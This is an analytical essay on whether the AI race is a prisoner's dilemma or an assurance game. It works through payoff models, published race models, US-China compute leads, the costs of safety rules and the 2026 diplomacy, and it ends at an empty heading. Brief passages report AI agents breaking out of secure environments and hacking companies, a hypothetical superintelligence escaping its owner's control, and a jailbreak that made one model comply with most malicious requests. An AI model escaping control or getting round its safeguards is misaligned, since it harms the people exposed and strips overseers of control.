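Suppose two developers each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to pause or race. Winning is worth 100 points to a developer, a safe outcome that both share is worth 60, being beaten is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both race, a catastrophe happens with probability r. Otherwise each is equally likely to win or be beaten, which averages 60 points, so each expects 60 × (1 − r). If only one races, the probability of catastrophe is s. The racer expects 100 × (1 − s) and the developer that paused expects 20 × (1 − s).

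The table gives one developer's expected points for four levels of danger.

| r | s | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 60 | 90 | 48 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 60 | 55 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

When r is 0.2 and s is 0.1, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 90 points instead of 60 if the other pauses, and 48 instead of 18 if the other races. So both race and get 48, though both could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the race argument describes it exactly. A bare promise to pause is worthless here because each side gains 30 points by breaking it.

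When r is 0.5 and s is 0.45, a developer whose rival pauses gets 55 by racing and 60 by pausing too, so it has no reason to cheat. If the rival races, the developer gets 30 by racing and 11 by pausing. Each developer therefore does best by matching the other. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Both pausing and both racing are equilibria, because in either case neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

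Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how much each developer trusts the other to pause. If a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability p, its expected payoff is 60p + 11(1 − p) from pausing and 55p + 30(1 − p) from racing. Pausing is better when 5p is more than 19(1 − p), so p must be above 19/24, or about 0.79. Two developers who both want a pause, and would both keep to it, will still race if each is only 70 percent sure that the other will pause.

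When r is 0.9 and s is 0.6, pausing is best whatever the other side does. The payoff is 60 for pausing and 40 for racing if the other side pauses, and 8 and 6 if it races. Each side would therefore pause without a treaty, as long as it had accurate information. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares this situation to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without an agreement because almost nobody would gain from it.

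When there is no danger, racing is always best, and two racers can expect 60 points each, the same as if both had paused. There is therefore no coordination failure to solve.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when racing alone stops being better than a shared pause. With these prizes, that happens when s passes 0.4. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* derives the general threshold as a probability of doom of W / (W + D), where W is how much better winning is than a world where nobody builds the technology, and D is how much worse doom is than that world. The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

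The formula doesn't include how bad it is to be beaten. If being beaten were worth 0 points instead of 20 in the assurance game above, the trust required would rise from 0.79 to 0.83, but a developer that was sure its rival would pause would still prefer to pause. So a greater fear of losing makes an agreement harder to reach, but it doesn't give either side a reason to break one it trusts the other to keep. People who make the race argument often treat the difficulty of reaching an agreement and the temptation to break it as the same problem.

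### What the players believe

The true values of r and s determine what happens to everyone, but developers choose based on what they believe those values are. Suppose one developer believes the dangers are mild, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the other believes they are severe, as in the assurance game. The optimist will race whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist, knowing this, will race too, because it expects a payoff of 30 from racing and 11 from holding back. It thinks the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but it can justify joining on the grounds that this adds only five percentage points to a risk that was already 45 percent.

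Two developers who both accept the severe estimates will still race if each thinks there is more than a 21 percent chance that the other is an optimist. Evidence of danger can therefore help prevent a race even if it persuades nobody new, as long as each developer learns that the other already accepts those estimates.

Partial progress on safety can make coordination harder. If research reduces the dangers from 0.5 and 0.45 to 0.2 and 0.1, two racers can expect 48 points instead of 30. But each side now has a reason to cheat on a pause worth 60, which trust alone could have sustained before. A somewhat safer technology may therefore need a stricter agreement, though this is not an argument against safety research.

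In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace argued that AI need not be an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, one side can hope to win by getting ahead, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", which can make rushing the losing move. She compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint anyway, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. She also listed factors that would decide whether rushing makes sense, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one side's safety work protects everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

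Nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers Grace had surveyed the previous summer put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more. Which game developers are playing also depends on how bad they think that outcome is compared with how good winning is. With the payoffs in the table, a 10 percent risk leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma, but for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10 percent is the threshold at which the game changes.

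The answer also depends on whose payoffs we count, because a race that is a prisoner's dilemma for the companies can be simply foolish from their customers' point of view. Grace points out that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a lot. For example, an executive who values the shared safe outcome at 30 points instead of 60, because the company would lose its lead, would race alone at any risk below 70 percent. Someone who values it at 60 would do so only below 40 percent.

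Grace's 2022 essay describes a case in which a developer should go slowly even though its rival is racing. In this case, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival is somewhat more likely than the developer to misuse a victory. Investing fully in safety reduces the developer's chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, but half of the benefit of its safety work carries over to the rival. In her model, the developer should still put everything into safety, because losing to a rival with safer AI is better than winning with unsafe AI. She calls her models flawed, and this result depends on the rival using the safety research. Still, it shows that a rival's racing is not enough to establish that a developer must race too.

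### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which is about how careful the racers will be. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

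A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than skimping on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by that reduction divided by μ, and each extra win is worth the team's safety level times e. But the reduction also raises the risk of disaster in the cases the team would have won anyway, which are 1 in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when the safety level is μ / (e × n), capped at 1. Safety therefore falls with more enmity or more teams, and rises when skill plays a greater role.

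Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

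The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. With two teams, it is more dangerous when each knows both capabilities than when each knows only its own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so the winner is likely to have cut corners only when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, strong teams also cut corners if a rival is close behind, and two teams are more often close together than both weak. The ranking can reverse when enmity and μ are both low.

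Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. Their model adds luck by making the chance of winning depend on the gap in performance multiplied by a number, m, that measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50. In the case they plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less hard, and small leads aren't worth much risk.

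Emery-Xu and his co-authors blame private information for the Cold War missile buildup, one of their historical examples, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' four, yet they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

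Most treaty proposals depend on transparency. The results of both models seem to warn against sharing information about how capable developers are, but a pause requires information about whether a rival is racing at all. Inspectors might be able to check that without revealing how good the rival's AI systems are.

The models also don't show that coordination is impossible, because they don't include the option to pause. Every team races and chooses only how careful to be. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and making agreements to avoid the outcome they calculated. Their paper is best understood as an estimate of how bad an uncoordinated race could be.

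### Races that the players can refuse

Later models let the players stay out of the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say that advocates of racing must believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want to survive. They argue that the same beliefs make racing dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the data centers before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. Whoever controlled the system could also use it to overthrow their own government. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game.

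This argument cleverly uses only the opponent's premises, but those dangers don't all support the conclusion equally. A prisoner's dilemma can also end in ruin for everyone. The race is an assurance game only if racing *alone* is worse than a shared pause. The threat of an attack and the loss of control both make racing alone worse. The concentration of power at home may not, because the leaders who would gain that power are often the people deciding whether to race.

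Katzke and Futerman also say that verification could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement, because the trust required falls as the gap between the payoffs of cooperation and a race widens. That is correct, but how much trust is required depends on invented numbers. In one example, the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. A state with those payoffs should cooperate if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. In another, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as that loss of control. It would then wait only if it was more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one.

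Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to calculate where the boundaries lie. Two states, one of which may have a lead, each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is measured against the benefit of a safe win, which is set at 1. Four outcomes are possible, which they call worlds:

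- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** both pausing and both racing are stable.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas put Preemption below a C of about 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to succeed. One state may also have a lead big enough to give it an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. In that case, with little uncertainty and a C of 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. An agreement between unequal rivals therefore has to offer the laggard something more than safety.

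The "moratorium" in Roussel and colleagues' model is closer to slow and careful development than to an indefinite ban, because when both states pause, one of them still wins eventually, with perfect safety. They also argue that leaders increasingly believe a catastrophe would do great harm, citing open letters, polls and government actions from 2023 on. One of their examples is President Biden's order on safety testing, which his successor revoked, so government policy clearly has not followed public worry, even if that worry has grown steadily.

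### An ordinary disagreement?

Accelerationists have a simpler explanation for the race, which often comes up in forum debates. They say developers build AI quickly because they want to, believing that the risk is low or the benefits are enormous. If so, developers are not trapped in the race, and their critics have mistaken an ordinary disagreement about facts and values for a failure of coordination.

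Matthew Barnett of Mechanize defended the part about values in the comments on a forum post, Grace (2025), *Winning the power to lose*. The post argued that nearly everyone is on the same side about AI risk, since we all benefit from a great future and from not being dead. Barnett replied that even people who agreed on every prediction could disagree about how bad it would be to delay medicines that might save their aging parents, or how bad a future run by unaligned AI would be. Adam Kaufman commented that some people would happily accept a 50 percent chance of death for a 50 percent chance of aligned superintelligence, while others would refuse a 10 percent chance of extinction for a 90 percent chance of utopia.

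The example with two developers supports this. Suppose the dangers are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both developers value a shared pause at 40 points instead of 60 because they think of the people who would die waiting for cures. A mutual race is still worth 48. This change in values, without any change in the facts, makes both prefer racing together to pausing together, so an agreement to pause would make both worse off by their own standards.

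This reply explains the behavior of optimists much better than that of pessimists. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more. They might race anyway because they value the benefits so highly. But people who race only because they like the odds have no reason to ask for limits on everyone, and Amodei did ask for such limits in autumn 2026. He seems more like someone who would prefer a slower race but cannot safely slow down alone.

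An ordinary disagreement about risk can also push developers into a race. A developer who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible will race, which gives more pessimistic developers a reason to follow. If the pessimists are right that falling behind would be worse, they have no good alternative. Billions of people who aren't developers also bear the risk, without having agreed to the optimist's estimate or values.

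### Repeated play, promises and more players

The game so far has had only one round, but real developers choose again whenever they plan a training run, which lets them punish cheating. If the points in the prisoner's dilemma are the returns from a single round, a developer that cheats gains an extra 30 points once. If its rival then races in every later round, the cheater gets 48 points instead of 60 each time, a loss of 12. Cheating therefore gains nothing if the developers expect at least two and a half more rounds. If they know which round is the last, however, both will cheat in every round. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both will cheat then, which leaves nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start.

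AI may have a last round of an unusual kind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that the race ends when someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replace human thinking in most work. In their model, each round has a probability p of ending without AGI, in which case the countries collect ordinary returns from AI and play again. If they can't punish cheating, a mutual slow pace is stable when

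((1 − p) / p) × (G − c) < C − F

G is what a country expects to gain at the finish by speeding up alone, and c is the shared loss from a riskier AGI. C is the ordinary return per round when both go slowly, and F is the return per round from speeding up alone. Suppose G is 20 and c is 10. C must then exceed F by only about 1.1 when p is 0.9, but by 10 when p is 0.5. An agreement based on everyday benefits therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI approaches, unless the countries also come to see the finish as more dangerous. If c exceeds G, the left side is negative, and the countries can keep to a slow pace even if C is slightly less than F.

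Two countries can sustain mutual restraint by threatening to race forever after any cheating, provided AGI is far enough off and each round of mutual restraint is better for both than a round of mutual racing. The threat is weak when AGI is close, because a country that has just built it may have nothing to fear from retaliation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a more hopeful result by adding risks that accumulate over a series of races and could create conditions for cooperation.

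A conditional promise, "I will pause if you do," works differently in the two main games. In the assurance game, one developer can pause first if its rival can see it do so, because the rival then gets 60 by pausing too and 55 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 90 by racing while the other developer pauses. To prevent this, the developer that paused must be able to detect the cheating and resume racing before the rival's head start matters. Both then race, and the cheater gets 48. If the chance of catching cheating in time is above 71 percent, the rival does better on average by pausing. An agreement is therefore possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it depends much more on inspection than on goodwill.

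The players can also change the payoffs. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyzes a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses something by leaving it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two countries is within certain ranges. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another paper from the center, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader may therefore have more room to be careful than the race argument implies.

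More players usually make an agreement harder. Suppose five developers face the assurance game and a single racer is enough to spoil the pause. If their decisions are independent, each will choose to pause only if it thinks each of the other four is more than 94 percent likely to do so, since 0.94 to the fourth power is about 0.78. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who thinks the danger is negligible. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams generally increase the risk, though they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability.

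Governments can reduce the number of players, because a law that binds every AI company in a country turns many decisions into one. Roussel and colleagues think computing power and talent are concentrated enough to justify a model with only two states, but they warn that a state is not a single player. An American president faces an election every four years, and a party trying to keep power may choose to race even when a pause would be better for the country.

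## Whether China would join and keep an agreement

The usual argument in Washington against slowing AI is that China would take the lead. Andreessen gave the accelerationist version in 2023, writing that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global AI dominance." He proposed following Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, which Reagan had summed up as "We win, they lose."

US officials made the same case in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays several of their remarks from Reuters. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the laboratories to answer for what they create, but thought it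 important to stay ahead of China. According to an essay by Li Yuhua (2026) on the Chinese website Huxiu, President Trump called the push for a slowdown a kind of plot and said that China would gain the most from it. Amodei also took the argument seriously, telling CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

### A prediction and a preference

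The argument rests on a prediction that China would refuse any agreement to slow down, or would sign one and cheat, and on a preference for the risks of a race over a world in which China leads. People can hold either view without the other. An American who dreads Chinese leadership but thinks Beijing would keep a deal should want one, while another who expects Beijing to cheat might still want the United States to slow down, if they fear runaway AI more than Chinese AI.

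Whether a pause is preferable depends on how bad each outcome is and how much a pause changes its likelihood. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of human extinction by 5 percentage points but make China 30 points likelier to build superintelligence first. The pause would be worthwhile only to someone who thinks extinction is more than six times as bad as China getting there first. Many people do think so. But if Chinese developers were also more careless, China getting there first would raise the risk of extinction, which would weaken the case for a pause.

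Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes a serious case for fearing Chinese leadership in AI. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation. When a US government center tested one version of DeepSeek's R1 model using a common trick for bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

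Those figures are good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse, but weaker evidence about whether a Chinese laboratory would lose control of a superintelligent system. American laboratories have had failures too. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, points to a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Both Hyams and Anthropic have a stake in this debate. Hyams, a former head of the jobs website Indeed, sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for limits on AI, and Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones.

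### How far ahead the United States is

The size of the American lead depends on how people measure it. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023, every model at the top of that scale was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated a lead of "at least several months" and called all such estimates uncertain.

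According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The previous edition based this comparison on scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On a scale of that kind, a 2.7 percent gap means that people prefer the leading model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Customers would therefore notice little difference, but the figure does not measure how long the weaker developer would need to catch up, or how the two models compare at work that most voters cannot judge.

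Chinese developers also came closer to the US frontier during 2026. In July the startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. A day later it ranked third on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, according to the newsletter *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks.

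When AI progress speeds up, the same lead in capability amounts to less time. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its index, and by four months, in the first part of 2026. This is only a rough stand-in for the gap between the United States and China, since some Chinese laboratories now keep their best models closed. Epoch AI also found that the top score had risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months to gain. The four-month gap implies a faster rate of about 24 points a year.

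The American lead in compute is much larger. Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an Epoch estimate that Hyams cites. Anthropic's paper instead compares new chip production, and puts the total processing power of Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens chip export controls.

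Each of these figures omits some of the compute that Chinese developers can use. Smugglers bring some chips into China. The Financial Times, which Anthropic cites, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and that export rules did not cover this because the companies were renting the chips, not buying them. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

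Rented and smuggled chips help explain how China stays only months behind with so little compute. So does distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Ideas also spread through publication and espionage. This copying matters to the argument about slowing down because a developer that relies partly on it needs others to make advances first.

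### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much safety rules threaten America's lead. He started from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he thought amounted to a lead of one to two years. He then considered what safety advocates were asking for. The main American bills would make the largest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon.

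Two nonprofits already did similar tests on budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work and compared this with a cost of $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. The tests would therefore add at most 0.1 percent to the cost of training. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 percent in total. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and technology that reports where chips are, which he expected to be demanded next. If training cost 2 percent more, a tenfold advantage would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

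Alexander left the answer in units of compute, but his own figures allow a conversion into time. If every tenfold increase in compute is worth one to two years, the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute advantage:

lead = (12 to 24 months) × log₁₀(advantage)

| Change | Compute advantage | Loss from a lead of 12 to 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None |
| Rules that add 2 percent to training costs | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
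| Rules that add 10 percent | 9.1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Rules that double training costs | 5 | 4 to 7 months |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute expected the United States to add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales. Alexander pointed out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had worked to loosen export controls. Hyams makes the same complaint about the administration, which reopened sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Supporters say the sales keep China from developing its own chips, but Alexander replied that China would use American chips and develop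 its own as well. So far the damage seems smaller than Alexander feared, since Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy with a license.

Alexander assumed that a tenfold compute advantage would put Chinese models one to two years behind, but they were only about seven months behind on Epoch's index. His conclusion about cheap rules still holds, because if ten times the compute gives a seven-month lead, adding 2 percent to costs shortens that lead by less than two days.

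Alexander also conceded that some regulation could hurt American competitiveness. China hopes to win by using AI widely in factories, schools and weapons, even if its models are a little worse. A 2024 Colorado law required institutions that use AI in decisions about people to assess it for discrimination every year and to offer appeals. Alexander thought laws like this, which burden thousands of small users, threatened competitiveness much more than rules for a few companies that spend billions on training.

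He even doubted whether safety rules would slow the United States relative to China at all. California's safety law requires companies to describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, and those protections also guard against Chinese spies. Technology that locates chips would make them harder to smuggle. China is also debating whether it can prioritize safety, so American rules might help the people there who want more of it.

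### What a pause would cost

A pause by one country is different because each month of it uses up a month of that country's lead. If the United States stopped for a year while Chinese developers kept up their pace, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit. Savings elsewhere in the budget cannot make up for this, so Alexander's 2 percent figure does not support a long pause by one country. Alexander noted that most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

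Hyams answers that Chinese companies "advance primarily at the pace of U.S. companies" because they copy American work, so an American slowdown would slow them too. He is probably partly right, because distillation helps a follower get close to the leader much more than it helps the follower pass it. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would have to find more of the improvements themselves. But they have excellent researchers, and Kimi K3 suggests that they could catch up. A short American pause would probably shrink the U.S. lead without reversing it, but a pause of several years would risk losing it.

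Pacing falls in between, and even a modest version would cause more delay than Alexander's rules. The AI Futures Project modeled what would happen if companies waited 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger AI in their research. Lifland reports that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by roughly 3.5 to 5 months. If only American companies waited, they could lose half or more of a seven-month lead.

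### What China has proposed and regulated

China's government often talks about AI governance. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to stay under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop it. China signed the declaration on AI risk at Britain's Bletchley Park summit the next month. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. But in September 2024 China declined to endorse principles for military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported at a meeting in Seoul.

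China objects both to particular rules and to being left out of making them. In November 2026 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, the spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. Beijing's emphasis on an equal right to develop AI would complicate talks about a pause, because holding every country at its current level would leave the United States ahead.

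Domestic rules are a better test of what China can do, because its companies have to obey them. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of swaying opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the system with the authorities. Hyams also mentions rules to protect children, restrictions on deepfakes, and a court ruling that companies cannot lay off workers on the ground that AI has replaced them. He writes that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, argued that AI threatened the Communist Party's rule and called for more control.

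Most of these rules govern what AI may say and do inside China, not how capable a model can become. But they show that Beijing will accept harm to its technology industry for the sake of control, and that it could make Chinese companies obey a limit on training. A ruling party that worries about losing power also has its own reason to fear AI that nobody can control. Still, it may see powerful AI as a way to keep power, and it could fear AI at home while being determined to match the Americans.

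Alexander thought in 2025 that Chinese leaders mostly did not believe in superintelligence. He wrote that they planned to accept being a year or two behind in models, spend about ten years catching up in chips, and win by putting AI to use faster. A government with that plan would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, but it would also see little reason to allow inspections to prevent something it didn't expect. Chinese leaders' views may have shifted since. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. A Chinese security analyst responded by comparing his country to people sharpening swords while the other side mounted a machine gun.

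### How Chinese commentators heard the call to slow down

When American executives called for pacing in September, Chinese commentators mostly saw it as an attempt to hold China back. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times. Ma thought that American firms had grown nervous because Chinese models were improving fast. He predicted that no company would really slow down, much as Johnson predicts that China would not.

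Li Yuhua called the proposal a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. If China joined a shared slowdown, Li argued, it could be bound by American standards for testing models, monitoring compute and checking compliance. If it refused, the world could blame it for rejecting responsibility for safety. Li noted that Amodei had compared a limit on AI progress to the arms talks between Washington and Moscow. Li took the logic to be that America may slow down a little for safety but must not let China narrow the gap.

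The suspicion has some basis. In the same letter that called for pacing, Amodei asked for stronger controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation. A Chinese official who read it would have seen a request for both countries to slow down alongside measures meant to slow China more. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is far enough behind prefers to race even when the leader pauses, which is a general reason to expect difficulty getting China to join and keep an agreement.

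But neither Ma nor Li speaks for the government, whose response was milder. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance, and called for open and inclusive development. In the remarks the Global Times reported, he neither accepted nor ruled out a slowdown.

### The meetings in Washington and Shenzhen

Less than two weeks after Amodei's letter, Xi arrived in Washington on a state visit. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a short bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two steps. It also said that the countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence",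 Trump's preferred name, but Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the US-China AI safety channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

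Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. He saw no conflict between this agreement and competition, and repeated that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination on the security risks of AI and for the technology to remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

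The announced results of these meetings include no limit on training, compute or capability, so they cannot show that China would accept one. They do contradict the idea that Beijing will not even discuss the danger. In November 2026 the American president, not Xi, publicly rejected international rules. Xi's position was easier to take, because coordination without specific limits requires China to give up nothing.

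Some people in China want the talks to go further. The state-run website China Economic Net (2026) welcomed the dialogue as an ongoing way to manage risk, and suggested that the two countries share experience and assess dangers together. In the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would give each government a clearer idea of how seriously the other takes the risk, though it would not slow development. Each government needs that knowledge before it can trust the other to pause.

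### Whether China would cheat

China has no record of keeping or breaking an agreement to limit AI, so people judge it by its conduct in other areas. A close precedent is the promise Xi and President Obama made in 2015 not to support hacking to steal trade secrets. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise. Skeptics can reasonably cite this as evidence that Beijing will drop a commitment that becomes inconvenient. However, the promise had no inspectors and no agreed penalty, and nobody proposes a pause on those terms.

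The American lead gives some protection against cheating. If both countries agreed to pause but China secretly kept training at its present pace, it would need about seven months to catch up, going by Epoch's longer-run average. It would probably take longer, because a hidden project could use only some of China's chips and would have no new American models to copy. The United States would therefore have months to detect a violation. Whether inspectors could do so in that time is a technical question, and it matters more than any judgment about whether China is trustworthy.

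The United States could also cheat. Chinese negotiators would have to consider that it owns far more chips than China, so an American violation could do more damage in less time. They have also watched one American president revoke another's order on AI safety. A treaty would have to satisfy both sides, though the debate in Washington is almost entirely about whether China can be trusted.

### Keep the lead or seek a deal

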